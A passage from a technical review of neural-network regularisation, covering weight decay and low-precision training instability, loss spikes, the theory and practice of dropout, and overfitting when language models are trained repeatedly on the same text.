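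To check this, D'Angelo and colleagues removed weight decay and adjusted the learning rate throughout training to reproduce the effective rate of the runs with decay. The loss curves matched over the whole run. In this setting, a learning-rate schedule can therefore do everything that weight decay does, provided training uses 32-bit numbers.

Most large language models train in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that is faster and needs less memory than the 32-bit format, float32. It covers the same range but keeps 7 bits of the fraction instead of 23, so the next number it can represent after 1 is about 1.008. In bfloat16, the runs with a matched learning rate diverged halfway through. D'Angelo and colleagues then trained GPT-2 on longer passages of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) with a learning rate of 0.001. Without decay, all three bfloat16 runs diverged late in training and never recovered,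 while training in float32 remained stable. Weight decay made bfloat16 training stable at the same learning rate. Lowering the rate to 0.0006 also prevented the divergence but slowed training. Kosson and colleagues also found that GPT-2 became unstable without decay in two of their three set-ups.

*The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram et al., 2026) traced a failure of this kind to the last layer, which gives every possible next token a score. Adding the same number to all the scores leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. Adam rescales each weight's update separately, which lets the average score drift. The drift would be harmless in exact arithmetic, but bfloat16 numbers between 256 and 512 are 2 apart. If the average drifts by 300, scores of 0.2 and 0.7 become 300.2 and 300.7, which both round to 300, and the difference between them is lost.

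The models used to study the failure had 404 million parameters and were trained on 96 billion tokens, about twelve times the compute-optimal amount for that size. At a high learning rate, a run could appear stable for most of training before its loss began to rise permanently. In smaller models, lower precision in the last layer made the failure happen earlier. Runs with that layer in float32 stayed stable, although their scores also grew. Using gradient descent with momentum for the last layer alone, which doesn't change the average score, also prevented the failure.

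Chen and colleagues turned off weight decay for these experiments because preliminary runs suggested that it delays the failure. This fits D'Angelo and colleagues' results, where the divergence also came late, was permanent and depended on low precision. Decay may well help in bfloat16 by keeping the scores small, but computing the last layer in higher precision removes the rounding error directly.

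### The edge of stability

Instability has causes other than low precision. In the regime described at the start, which researchers call the edge of stability, the sharpness rises to about 2/η and stays near it.

A feedback loop keeps the sharpness there. Let x be the displacement of the weights along the sharpest direction, and let the sharpness be 2/η + y. One step of gradient descent multiplies x by

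1 − η(2/η + y) = −(1 + ηy).

If y is positive, the weights jump from side to side by increasing amounts. But large jumps push the weights towards flatter regions, which lowers y. Once y is negative, the jumps shrink and the sharpness begins to rise again.

An L2 penalty adds λ to the curvature in every direction, so the sharpness of the original loss should settle at 2/η − λ. Saether and colleagues tested this prediction in small networks trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, using the full training set at every step. In both architectures they tried, weight decay slowed the rise in sharpness and delayed arrival at the edge of stability.

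After that, the architectures behaved differently. In convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, sharpness reached the usual threshold, and decay damped the oscillations around it. In a fully connected network with 200 hidden units, sharpness also settled at the expected level under weak decay, but strong decay lowered it far more than predicted. With η = λ = 0.02, it settled at about 80 instead of the expected 99.98. Six random starting points gave consistent results.

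Saether and colleagues attribute the drop to decay shrinking all the weights together, which can itself lower the sharpness. If this shrinking lowers the sharpness faster than the rest of the update raises it, the sharpness stops rising before it reaches 2/η. When they measured both effects during training, the fully connected networks crossed the predicted tipping point under strong decay, but the convolutional networks never did. The reason for this difference is still unknown.

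A sharpness below 2/η doesn't prove that a run has left the edge of stability. A sharpness of 80 is below that threshold, and if the loss were quadratic with that curvature, each step would multiply the displacement by −0.6, so any oscillation would soon die out. But after about 7,000 steps the loss started to rise on many individual steps while falling overall, as it does at the edge.

These results support only part of the common belief that decay stabilises training. Decay slowed the approach to the edge, damped oscillations in one architecture and lowered the curvature in the other. In the fully connected network, it also reduced how strongly a change in the weights can alter the predictions. But the results don't show that decay prevents spikes or divergence, and the feedback loop already keeps runs without decay from diverging. The experiments also don't cover small batches, Adam or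 large models.

### How decay can destabilise training

In scale-invariant layers, by contrast, shrinking the weights increases sharpness. Differentiating L(αw) = L(w) twice shows that the curvature is proportional to 1/‖w‖², so halving the weights quadruples it. Weight decay therefore moves the network towards the stability threshold.

Li, Zhou and Xu (2026), in *Weight-norm Criticality*, turned this into a minimum size for the weights. Let ρ be ‖w‖² times the sharpness within the layer, a product that doesn't change when w is rescaled. The sharpness stays below 2/η only if

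‖w‖ ≥ √(ηρ/2).

In MNIST experiments on networks with four hidden layers, stronger decay produced larger loss spikes when the networks used batch or layer normalisation. The same networks had no spikes without normalisation, so decay alone was not the cause. In other small networks, pronounced spikes coincided with periods when a layer's norm stayed below a closely related limit that uses the curvature along the gradient.

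Spikes also became more frequent with stronger decay in a transformer with 187 million parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. However, the experiment compared λ values of 0, 0.5 and 1, and the two nonzero values are five and ten times the typical setting. Transformers are also not exactly scale-invariant, so the formula applies to them only loosely. Li and colleagues found that the sharpest direction in a small transformer lay mostly in its fully connected blocks. Exempting these blocks from decay in the larger model made spikes rarer and lowered the training loss.

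Amin, Chang and Khanna (2026), in *When Does Scale-Invariant Optimization Become Unstable?*, derived an exact rule for how the effective learning rate changes from one step to the next. Let a = 1 − ηλ and Φ = η/(a‖w‖²), which is the effective rate with a small correction for decay. Decay multiplies ‖w‖² by a², and the gradient step multiplies it by 1 + Φ²G². Therefore

Φ_next = B·Φ / (1 + Φ²G²), where B = (η_next/η) / (a·a_next).

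The schedule factor B depends only on the learning rate and λ. The effective rate can rise only if B is above 1, and then it does rise unless the growth of the weights offsets B. With constant η and λ, B equals 1/(1 − ηλ)², which is always above 1. Weight growth then balances B when ΦG = √(B − 1), or about √(2ηλ), which is the turn per step derived above.

If the learning rate η suddenly falls tenfold, the rule gives a B of about 0.1 for one step, and the effective rate also falls tenfold. B is then above 1 again, so the weights shrink and the effective rate rises. If G is unchanged, the effective rate settles at a value only √10, or about 3.2, times lower than its old balance.

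Amin and colleagues proved that this balance can be unstable in a normalised linear regression with uncorrelated inputs and no noise. As the weights approach the right direction, the gradient fades and no longer enlarges them. Decay keeps shrinking them, so the effective rate rises until a step overshoots. With η = 0.5 and λ = 0.05, the weights at balance jump back and forth across the correct direction, landing 6.4° to either side. A small deviation from this pattern grows by about 1.2% per step. Lowering the learning rate enough to bring B below 1 restores convergence.

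The proof doesn't carry over directly to ordinary training. Noise from small batches keeps the gradients from fading, so the weights keep growing and can offset the decay. The layers Kosson and colleagues measured did settle near their balance.

The rule is exact for any scale-invariant layer trained by gradient descent with weight decay. Amin and colleagues confirmed it to within rounding error in image classifiers and in language models with up to twelve layers. Adam follows a corresponding rule, in which growing weights reduce the effective learning rate less than they do under gradient descent.

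They also trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 with schedules that held B constant, and accuracy peaked sharply at B = 1. Changing B by 2% in either direction lowered accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. This is weaker evidence for a special boundary at B = 1 than it seems, because each value of B implies a very different learning-rate schedule. With λ = 0.05, holding B at 0.98 halves the learning rate at least every 35 steps, so learning soon stops. Holding B at 1.02 leaves the rate near 0.2 indefinitely. At B = 1 the rate falls roughly as 1/t, where t is the number of steps, which is a sensible schedule for other reasons.

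### Loss spikes in large runs

Loss spikes in large training runs have several causes, and the effect of weight decay depends on the cause. Experiments in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) produced spikes early in training by shortening the warm-up, the initial period in which the learning rate rises to its peak, or by raising the peak. The spikes also occurred with Muon, an optimiser that is usually more stable than AdamW, which suggests that the shape of the loss is responsible. At typical settings, weight decay can do little about these early spikes because it takes tens of thousands of steps to shrink the weights appreciably.

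Weight decay has more time to act before failures that occur later in training, but it may only postpone them. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) describes sudden rises in the loss during the training of large chemistry models, from which the runs did not recover. Stronger decay only delayed these rises. A much lower learning rate prevented them, but it slowed training and led to a higher final loss. Models with fewer than ten layers had no such failures.

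Spikes remain common at the largest scales. *K2-Horizon* (2026) documents them in a family of language models with up to 375 billion parameters. In the 32-billion-parameter model, only 52% of the spikes fell in the first 40% of training, compared with the vast majority in an earlier model of similar design. The size of the gradient was a poor predictor of spikes, so the team relied on restarting runs and returning to earlier saved weights.

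## How dropout works and what it penalises

Weight decay shrinks every weight by the same rule, regardless of the training data. Dropout disrupts the signals between units, so its effect depends on the data and on how the units interact. In a linear model, dropout amounts to a form of weight decay. In deeper networks this equivalence no longer holds, and part of the benefit comes from the noise that dropout adds to training.

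### One training step

For each training example, dropout draws a new random mask that switches off each unit in a layer independently with probability p, the dropout rate. It divides the outputs of the surviving units by 1 − p. Training then computes the loss and gradient of this thinned network and updates the weights as usual.

Suppose a layer outputs 2, 1, 3 and 4, the dropout rate p is 0.5, and the mask keeps the first and third units. Dropout divides the outputs of those two units by 1 − p, so the next layer receives 4, 0, 6 and 0. The weights into and out of the two dropped units get no gradient from this example. The division keeps each unit's average output the same, because a unit that outputs 2 sends 4 half the time and 0 the other half. At prediction time all the units stay on, and their outputs need no rescaling.

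The original version did not rescale the surviving outputs during training and instead multiplied the weights by 1 − p at prediction time. Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues, who invented the method, note in *Dropout* (2014) that the two versions are equivalent if the learning rate and starting weights are adjusted to match. They usually dropped hidden units at a rate of 0.5 and inputs at 0.2. On MNIST, the test error hardly changed as the rate for hidden units varied between 0.2 and 0.6.

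The masks make the gradients noisy, and training took two to three times as long as without dropout. Srivastava and colleagues therefore recommended learning rates 10 to 100 times higher than usual. Such rates can make the weights grow very large, so the researchers also capped the size of the weights leading into each hidden unit. Dropout was used here to reduce overfitting, but it made training harder to keep stable, and the cap compensated for that.

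### An average over many networks

A network with n units that can drop out contains 2ⁿ thinned networks, or about a million if n is 20. They all share the same weights, and each is sampled rarely or never during training. Averaging the predictions of many separately trained networks usually reduces error, but training them all takes a lot of computation. Dropout approximates such an average while training only one network, and it uses the full network in place of the average at prediction time.

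In a linear model, the full network's output exactly equals the average output of the thinned networks. If one layer of hidden units feeds directly into the output probabilities, and only those units drop out, the full network gives the geometric mean of the thinned networks' probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1. Hinton and colleagues point out that in this second case, unless the thinned networks all make the same predictions, the full network gives the correct answer a higher log probability than they do on average.

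With more nonlinear layers, the full network only approximates the average output over dropout masks. Helmbold and Long (2017) give a small example in *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks*. Two inputs feed two ReLU hidden units, which feed one output, and every weight is 1. For the input (1, −1), each hidden unit receives 0, so the full network outputs 0. Under dropout, each input and hidden unit is dropped with probability 0.5, and the values of those kept are doubled. The output is 8 if only the second input is dropped (probability 1/16) and 4 if one hidden unit is dropped as well (probability 2/16). Every other mask gives 0, so the average output is 1.

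The approximation worked well in practice. When Srivastava and colleagues kept dropout on and averaged the predictions of randomly sampled thinned networks on MNIST, they needed about 50 samples per image to match the single full network. More samples improved on it only slightly.

### The original experiments

Srivastava and colleagues tested dropout on images, speech and text, and found lower test error on every dataset:

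| Dataset | Test error without dropout | Test error with dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of house numbers (SVHN) | 3.95% | 2.55% |
| CIFAR-10 | 14.98% | 12.61% |
| CIFAR-100 | 43.48% | 37.20% |
| Speech sounds (TIMIT) | 23.4% | 21.8% |
| Topics of news articles (Reuters) | 31.05% | 29.62% |

Some of the results without dropout came from other research groups, so dropout was not always the only difference. A comparison on MNIST was better controlled because it used one architecture and tuned the settings of each method separately. Weight decay alone gave an error of 1.62%, and adding dropout lowered it to 1.25%. The cap on incoming weights gave 1.35% without dropout and 1.05% with it. Much of the improvement over weight decay therefore came from the cap, but dropout reduced the error in both cases.

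The gain also depended on the amount of data. It was small on the Reuters articles, where about 200,000 training examples already limited overfitting. Dropout gave no improvement on MNIST with only 100 or 500 training images. Srivastava and colleagues explain that their network, which had about four million weights, could memorise so few images despite dropout's noise. The gain grew as they added images, then declined.

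Dropout can still help on fairly small datasets. On a genetics problem with 2,932 training examples, a network with dropout scored 567 bits on a measure where higher is better, compared with 440 for an ordinary network whose training was stopped early. A Bayesian neural network, which averages over many settings of the weights according to how well each fits the data, scored 623 but was slower to train and harder to scale.

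### The penalty in a linear model

We can calculate exactly what dropout penalises in a linear model with squared error. The prediction is f = Σ wⱼxⱼ. Dropout multiplies each input xⱼ by a random number mⱼ, which is 0 with probability p and 1/(1 − p) otherwise. This number has mean 1 and variance

1/(1 − p) − 1 = p/(1 − p).

The noisy prediction f̃ = Σ wⱼxⱼmⱼ therefore has mean f. Because the mⱼ are independent, its variance is p/(1 − p) · Σ wⱼ²xⱼ². The expected squared error of any random prediction is the squared error of its mean plus its variance, so

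E(f̃ − y)² = (f − y)² + p/(1 − p) · Σ wⱼ²xⱼ².

Training with dropout thus minimises, on average, the ordinary loss plus a penalty on squared weights.

For example, take two identical inputs, both equal to 1, and p = 0.5, so that p/(1 − p) = 1. The weights (5, −4) and (0.5, 0.5) both predict 1. The penalty is 25 + 16 = 41 for the first pair and 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 for the second. The four possible masks show where the difference comes from:

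| Inputs kept | Output with weights (5, −4) | Output with weights (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 2 | 2 |
| First only | 10 | 1 |
| Second only | −8 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

Both columns average 1, but the first pair relies on a large positive term cancelling a large negative one, which fails when dropout removes one input.

An L2 penalty with λ = 2 would give the same values, 41 and 0.5, because both inputs here equal 1. The two penalties differ when the inputs differ in size. Measuring a length in centimetres instead of metres makes the input 100 times larger, so the weight must be 100 times smaller to give the same prediction. This reduces the L2 penalty on that weight by a factor of 10,000 but doesn't change the dropout penalty. Srivastava and colleagues describe dropout in linear regression as ridge regression in which each weight's penalty depends on how much its input varies.

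Over a whole training set, dropout acts like a separate ridge penalty for each weight, with strength

λⱼ = p/(1 − p) · sⱼ²,

where sⱼ² is the sum of the squares of input j over all the examples. If the inputs are uncorrelated, the ridge shrinkage factor s²/(s² + λ) then comes to 1 − p for every weight. A dropout rate of 0.5 halves all the weights, however many examples there are. With an ordinary ridge penalty of fixed strength, by contrast, the shrinkage fades as the data accumulate.

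This also tells us how the best dropout rate should behave. Setting λⱼ to the best ridge penalty for a single weight, σ²/w*², gives

p/(1 − p) = σ²/(sⱼ²w*²).

With a noise variance of 1, a true weight of 1 and inputs of size 1, the best dropout rate is about 9% for 10 examples and 0.1% for 1,000. The best rate rises with the amount of noise and falls as the number of examples grows.

### A penalty that adapts to the data

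Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, extended the calculation to logistic regression, which turns the score Σ wⱼxⱼ into a probability q that the example belongs to a given class. For small perturbations, dropout adds approximately

½ · p/(1 − p) · Σᵢ qᵢ(1 − qᵢ) Σⱼ xᵢⱼ²wⱼ²

to the loss, where i runs over the training examples. The factor q(1 − q) is 0.25 for a completely uncertain prediction and about 0.01 for one made with 99% confidence. A large weight therefore costs little if its input is usually zero, or if the predictions are confident whenever the input is present. In document classification, a word that occurs in one document in a hundred incurs about a hundredth of the penalty that the same weight would incur on a word in every document, if the predictions are equally confident.

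Wager and colleagues describe dropout as, to a first approximation, an L2 penalty on each weight in proportion to its Fisher information, which measures how precisely the data determine that weight. Dropout therefore constrains the weights that the data determine well more than the rest. AdamW similarly penalises weights with large gradients more. *Information Geometry of Dropout Training* (2022) also connects dropout's penalty to the Fisher information, and supports the connection with numerical experiments.

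Wager and colleagues compared dropout with L2 regularisation in a simulation designed to favour dropout. All the useful information was in 50 inputs, each active 4% of the time, and another 1,000 inputs were always active but useless. They tuned both methods, trained on 75 examples and repeated the experiment 100 times. On test examples with some useful inputs active, dropout was right 73% of the time and L2 regularisation 66%. Over all test examples, the gap was smaller, at 55% against 53%, because many of them contained no useful information.

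In logistic regression, the dropout penalty doesn't depend on the labels, so unlabelled examples can help to estimate it. Wager and colleagues used this to improve on the best previous results for classifying film reviews.

### Where the likeness to weight decay fails

The approximation assumes that dropping an input changes the score only a little, which is false for an input with a large weight. *On the Inductive Bias of Dropout* (Helmbold and Long, 2014) analyses the exact penalty for logistic regression and finds that it need not grow with the weights.

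Suppose that only one weight is nonzero and that it grows without limit. With probability p, its input drops out and the model assigns both classes equal probability, giving a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. Otherwise the prediction is as confident as before. The penalty therefore approaches a limit of p ln 2, while an L2 penalty would keep growing. The approximate formula is wrong here too, since it falls to zero as the prediction becomes confident.

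Several weights can grow together at little cost if they all push the prediction the same way, but the penalty grows without limit if they oppose each other. Take two inputs equal to 1 again, with p = 0.5, and multiply the weights by a large number c:

| Weights | Exact dropout penalty for large c |
|---|---|
| (c, 0) | approaches 0.35 |
| (0.5c, 0.5c) | approaches 0.17 |
| (5c, −4c) | grows like 2c |

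Dropout penalises the agreeing pair half as much as the single weight because the model has no information to predict from only when both inputs are dropped. For the same reason, raising a weight from zero can lower the penalty.

Neither dropout nor an L2 penalty is better for all data. Helmbold and Long constructed a problem in which one input is nearly perfect but needs a much larger weight than the other. Dropout at rates up to 0.5 allows this weight and makes no errors, while an L2 penalty with λ between 0.01 and 1 prevents it and misclassifies at least one example in seven. In another problem, the first input is right 90% of the time, while the remaining inputs always give the correct answer by a majority of one vote. With a weak L2 penalty, the classifier learns to use the majority vote. Dropout at a rate of 0.5 makes that narrow majority unreliable. When the number of inputs is even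 and above 125, training therefore puts too much weight on the first input, and the classifier is wrong at least 10% of the time.

In networks with hidden layers, the dropout penalty can even be negative. In the two-input example above, where the full network outputs 0, suppose the correct answer is 8. The squared error without dropout is 64. With dropout the output is 8 with probability 1/16, 4 with probability 2/16 and 0 otherwise, so the expected error is

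(1/16) · 0 + (2/16) · 16 + (13/16) · 64 = 54.

The penalty is 54 − 64 = −10. If the correct answer were 0, the penalty for the same weights and input would be +6. The penalty therefore depends on the labels, unlike in logistic regression. Because it can be negative, dropout sometimes rewards a network for being unstable.

Helmbold and Long also proved that the dropout penalty can grow exponentially with depth. Suppose that every layer has 16 units, every weight is 1/8 and every input is 1. Each layer then doubles the signal. Each extra layer adds 2λ to the L2 penalty but more than quadruples the dropout penalty, mostly because the output doubles. The ratio of the dropout penalty to the squared output is (17/16)ᵈ − 1 for a network with d layers of weights. This ratio also grows exponentially, but it starts small.

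Scaling a ReLU unit's incoming weight up and its outgoing weight down by the same factor changes the L2 penalty but not the dropout penalty, because the thinned networks still compute the same functions. In this respect, dropout penalises the function and how its computation is divided among the units, rather than the particular weights that represent it, as weight decay does.

### Dropout and co-adaptation

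Dropout's inventors attributed its success to reducing co-adaptation. In ordinary training, a unit can learn to correct the mistakes of particular other units, and such arrangements often fit the training set but fail on new data. Dropout makes the other units unreliable, so each unit has to be useful alongside many different combinations of them. As evidence, Srivastava and colleagues trained two networks to compress and reconstruct MNIST digits, one with dropout and one without. Individual hidden units in the dropout network detected recognisable strokes, edges and spots, while those in the other didn't seem to detect anything meaningful on their own, although both networks reconstructed test images about equally well.

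The linear example supports part of this explanation, since the weights (5, −4) are co-adapted and dropout penalises them heavily. But dropout can also create co-adaptation. Helmbold and Long considered a network that should output 1 when all its inputs are 1, and 0 when they are all 0. This task doesn't require negative weights, but they proved that, with more than 18 inputs and enough hidden units, every network that minimises the expected dropout loss has at least one.

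This happens because the number of surviving inputs varies from mask to mask, and negative weights can cancel this variation. For instance, one hidden unit can respond to the first input, another to the second only if the first is missing, a third to the third only if the first two are missing, and so on. Exactly one of these units responds as long as any input survives, so their total is steady, but each unit is useful only because the others are there. The effect also appears in ordinary training, though not reliably. In 1,000 small training runs on this task, the network trained with dropout ended with more negative weights than its counterpart in 584 cases and fewer in 338.

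Dropout can also favour duplicate units. Suppose that dropout applies only to the last hidden layer and that the output is the sum of its units' contributions cₖ. By the same calculation as before, the penalty is p/(1 − p) · Σ cₖ². At p = 0.5, one unit contributing 1 incurs a penalty of 1, while ten units contributing 0.1 each incur a total penalty of 0.1. For a given output, the penalty is smallest when all the units contribute as equally as their shapes allow on every training example. This favours condensation, the alignment of units, which weight decay also produces. It conflicts slightly with the original account, in which Srivastava and colleagues dismissed making many copies of each unit as a poor way to cope with dropout.

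In *Analytic theory of dropout regularization*, Mori and Mignacco (2025) found that dropout can make units more independent even when they share a task. They analysed a network with two hidden units that both learn the same feature from noisy data. Without dropout, the units always train on the same examples and pick up similar errors, which add up in the output. With dropout, each unit sometimes trains without the other, so their errors differ and partly cancel. Each unit learned the feature less well, but the network predicted better.

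Dropout therefore discourages only some forms of co-adaptation. It penalises arrangements that fail when a unit is dropped, but it encourages units to cooperate, through copies or negative weights, when this keeps the output steady.

### Noise as a second source of regularisation

The analysis so far covers the expected loss, averaged over all masks. Actual training draws one mask at a time, which adds noise to the gradient. In *The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout*, Wei, Kakade and Ma (2020) separated the change in the expected loss, which they call the explicit effect, from the consequences of the noise, which they call the implicit effect.

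To test this, they drew k masks for each example and averaged the resulting gradients, which leaves the expected loss unchanged but divides the variance of the dropout noise by k. If only the explicit effect mattered, k should make no difference. In recurrent language models on two text datasets, validation performance got markedly worse as k grew. With k = 32, the models still overfitted less than without dropout, so the explicit effect also helped.

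Wei and colleagues then put the noise back. At k = 4, they drew two further masks, took the difference between their gradients, and added it to the update with a factor of

√(½ · (1 − 1/k)).

The difference of two gradients has mean zero and twice the noise variance of a single gradient, so this restores the original amount of noise without changing the expected loss. Performance returned to the level of ordinary dropout. This is stronger evidence than the first comparison alone because it shows that adding the noise back is enough to recover the performance lost to averaging.

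They also derived an approximate formula for the explicit effect in deep networks. The penalty is large when strongly active hidden units have a large influence on the output, especially on answer probabilities that are not close to 0 or 1. Dropout thus encourages stability to changes in the hidden units on the training examples, which isn't the same as stability to a chosen change in the input. Replacing dropout with formulas for both effects gave about the same performance in recurrent networks and transformers.

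The formula also links dropout to flat minima. It involves the curvature of the loss with respect to the hidden units' outputs, while sharpness is the curvature with respect to the weights. The two are closely related because a weight affects the loss only through the signal into the next layer. Earlier experiments found that flatter minima tend to have lower test error, and that the noise of small batches leads training towards them. Wei and colleagues compare dropout noise to small-batch noise, but their experiments with k masks measured performance, not flatness.

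The balance between the effects can change with network size. *Phase Diagram of Dropout for Two-Layer Neural Networks in the Mean-Field Regime* (Chizat, Marion and Yesbay, 2025) studies networks whose output is the average of the contributions of n units. Dropping units at a fixed rate adds noise to this average, with a variance that falls as 1/n, so the explicit penalty fades as the network gets wider. The behaviour of very wide networks then depends on how the learning rate and the dropout rate change with width.

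### The best dropout rate

Practitioners usually choose p by trial and error. Mori and Mignacco derived the best rate for a simplified problem in which a "student" network learns to imitate a fixed "teacher" network from noisy examples. Both networks have one hidden layer, and training changes only the student's first-layer weights and uses each example once. In the limit of very many inputs, a few equations describe the whole course of training exactly.

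Early in training, the best dropout rate rises with the label noise. For two student units, one teacher unit and a learning rate of 1 in the formula's units, the formula gives a dropout rate of about 9% when the labels contain no noise and 66% when the noise has variance 1. The best rate also rises with the number of hidden units in the student. However, if the learning rate is tuned together with the dropout rate, the best choice at this stage is no dropout, because the high learning rate caused much of the noise-fitting that dropout was correcting.

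The error then levels off for a while, during which every student unit learns the same mixture of the teacher's units. For small learning rates and wide students, the best dropout rate on this plateau is 1/12, or about 8%, and the gain is modest. At larger learning rates, the student fits noise again, and the best dropout rate is usually higher.

Without dropout, the student's units eventually specialise, each one matching a particular teacher unit, and the error falls again. Mori and Mignacco proved that dropout above a critical rate prevents this in the small-learning-rate limit, when the student and teacher are the same size. The units then stay on the plateau however long training lasts. The best rate therefore depends on the length of training as well as the noise:

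| Standard deviation of label noise | Best choice in their example |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | Little or no dropout throughout |
| 0.7 | More dropout for a short run, less for a long one |
| 1 | Enough dropout to prevent specialisation |

The dependence on noise agrees with the linear calculation. But because every example is new, the theory describes how a network fits noise as examples arrive, not how it memorises a training set over many epochs. The rates cannot be used as a guide for real networks.

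### When no path survives

Dropout can also fail by disconnecting the network's input from its output, as happens when a mask removes every unit in a hidden layer. Devlin and Sanders (2025), in *Dropout Neural Network Training Viewed from a Percolation Perspective*, studied how often this happens using ideas from percolation theory, which originally described whether a fluid can flow through a porous material.

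Consider a network with L hidden layers of W units each, where every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. A layer loses all its units with probability pᵂ, so at least one path survives with probability

(1 − pᵂ)ᴸ.

When dropout removes each unit with probability 0.5, at least one path from input to output survives 99% of the time in a network with ten layers of ten units, but only 4% of the time in one with fifty layers of four units.

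The transition between these cases is abrupt in deep networks. The probability that at least one path survives approaches 1 if the width grows faster than the logarithm of the depth, and 0 if it grows more slowly. At p = 0.5 and a depth of 1,000 layers, the critical width is about ten units, which gives a probability of about 38%. With twenty units per layer, the probability is 99.9%.

When dropout leaves no path from input to output, a network without biases (constants added to the units' sums) gets a gradient of zero and learns nothing from that step. Devlin and Sanders proved that the expected distance the weights move during training is at most a constant times the probability of a path times the sum of the learning rates. For a network of fixed width, the number of steps needed to move the weights appreciably therefore grows at least exponentially with depth, and doubly exponentially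 if the learning rate falls as 1/t. Paths are more likely to survive in DropConnect, a variant that drops individual weights instead of units, because W² connections link each pair of adjacent layers of width W. But networks that are sufficiently narrow relative to their depth still have the same problem.

Networks with biases can still change their weights when no path survives, but those updates can't use the input. Devlin and Sanders argue informally that this also harms learning, and they leave open whether the effect occurs in practical architectures. The formula suggests that the effect is rare in ordinary fully connected networks, whose layers have hundreds or thousands of units. Many deep networks also have skip connections, which provide further paths by carrying signals around layers. Noisy gradients probably better explain why training with dropout is generally slow.

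### Dropout and batch normalisation

Dropout became less common in image classifiers after batch normalisation was introduced in 2015. The two methods conflict because dropout changes the variance of the signals during training but not at prediction time. At prediction time, batch normalisation uses running averages of the mean and standard deviation from training, which include the dropout noise.

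For a sum z = Σ wⱼhⱼ of hidden outputs hⱼ, dropout raises the variance during training from Var(z) to

Var(z) + p/(1 − p) · Σ wⱼ²E[hⱼ²].

The extra term is the linear dropout penalty again, averaged over the examples. Suppose a single hidden output has mean 1 and variance 1, its weight is 1, and p = 0.5. The variance is then 3 during training and 1 at prediction time. Batch normalisation still divides by √3 at prediction time, so the normalised signal has a standard deviation of 0.58 instead of 1, and the next layer receives signals on a different scale from those it was trained on. Such errors can build up over many layers. Making the layers wider doesn't generally help, because both terms grow with the number of units.

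Using dropout only after the last batch normalisation layer avoids the mismatch, as does measuring the variances again with dropout switched off. But dropout also became less necessary in image classifiers. Batch normalisation adds some noise of its own, because each example's normalised signal depends on the other examples in the batch. Early image classifiers such as AlexNet also had most of their weights in large fully connected layers near the output, where dropout was most useful. The residual networks that replaced them have only a small fully connected layer, and the original versions used batch normalisation throughout and no dropout.

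In older networks, dropout could still help convolutional layers, even though they have few weights. On photographs of house numbers, Srivastava and colleagues reduced the error from 3.95% to 3.02% with dropout in the fully connected layers alone, and to 2.55% by adding it to the convolutional layers. Wei and colleagues noted in 2020 that very large image classifiers such as EfficientNet-B7 still often used dropout, and that it was the norm in both small and large language models.

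## Overfitting in language models trained once or many times on the same text

Dropout was the norm in language models in 2020, but many of the largest ones were trained without it. Xue, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *To Repeat or Not To Repeat*, list GPT-3, PaLM, LLaMA, Chinchilla and Gopher among the models with more than 10 billion parameters that used no dropout. Such models are usually trained on the same text only once or a few times, so they have little opportunity to overfit.

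That is changing because new text is running short. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that web text grows by 3% a year, while the computing power spent on pre-training (the main phase of training, on general text) grows fourfold. Developers can use the extra computing power to train on the same text many times, but then overfitting returns.

### One pass over fresh text

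Let wₜ be the weights before step t, and let xₜ be the batch of text for that step. If xₜ has played no part in training so far, the loss on xₜ is an unbiased estimate of the loss on new text. The same holds for the gradient:

average of ∇L(wₜ; xₜ) = ∇L_new(wₜ).

Gradient descent then directly optimises the error on new text. A step may make the model memorise details of xₜ, but this doesn't lower the loss on the next batch, which contains different text. On a second pass the equation fails, because wₜ already depends on xₜ. The loss on xₜ can now fall because the model has memorised the passage, even if it predicts new text no better. Real corpora contain some duplicates, so even a single pass usually repeats some text.

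This is why D'Angelo and colleagues found almost no gap between training and validation loss in their language models. Dropout has little overfitting to prevent in this setting, but its noise still slows learning. *One Epoch Is All You Need* (2019) tested this on a transformer with 45 million parameters. With the same number of training steps, one pass over 450 million tokens worked better than ten passes over 45 million, and adding dropout to the single pass made the model worse.

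Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, ran a more thorough test. They trained BERT, which learns to fill in masked words, on 10 billion tokens of web text. They also trained two Pythia models (160 million and 1.4 billion parameters), which learn to predict the next token. They used dropout rates of 0, 0.1 and 0.3.

The models initially trained without dropout did best on every measure. They had lower loss on held-out text, and the Pythia models among them more often gave the grammatical sentence in a pair a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. In the larger Pythia model, a dropout rate of 0.15 reduced performance less than 0.3. Liu and colleagues switched dropout on in all the models for further training on specific tasks, which took two or three passes over a small dataset. After this training, BERT models initially trained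 without dropout answered questions better and were marginally better at judging whether one sentence follows from another.

Models trained without dropout were also easier to edit with one of two methods for changing a stored fact, but the other method showed no difference. Liu and colleagues suggest that dropout leads a model to store several independent copies of a fact, so an edit has to change all of them. This explanation would fit dropout's tendency to favour duplicate units, but they didn't look for the copies directly.

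The experiments also included early dropout, which is active only at the start of training. The idea comes from a 2023 paper, *Dropout Reduces Underfitting*. As Liu and colleagues summarise the paper, early dropout reduces underfitting, which is a failure to learn patterns in the data, and the benefit is smaller if dropout stays on throughout. They used dropout for only the first 35% of training, and the resulting models were still worse than models trained without dropout.

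This counts against early dropout for language models trained in a single pass, but the test used only one schedule, with an abrupt end. The larger Pythia model also trained on batches of only four sequences, so its gradients were very noisy even without dropout, and extra noise may have done more harm than usual. The result for ordinary dropout is firmer, because BERT trained on batches of 384 sequences and also did best without it.

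### What a repeated token is worth

Before asking how well regularisation deals with repetition, it helps to know how much repetition costs. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured this by comparing models trained on repeated text with models of the same size trained once on fresh text. Let U be the number of unique tokens and R the number of passes, so that the model trains on D = RU tokens in total. Let U_eq be the number of fresh tokens that would give the same loss in a single pass. The value of a repeated token is then

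η = (U_eq − U) / (D − U).

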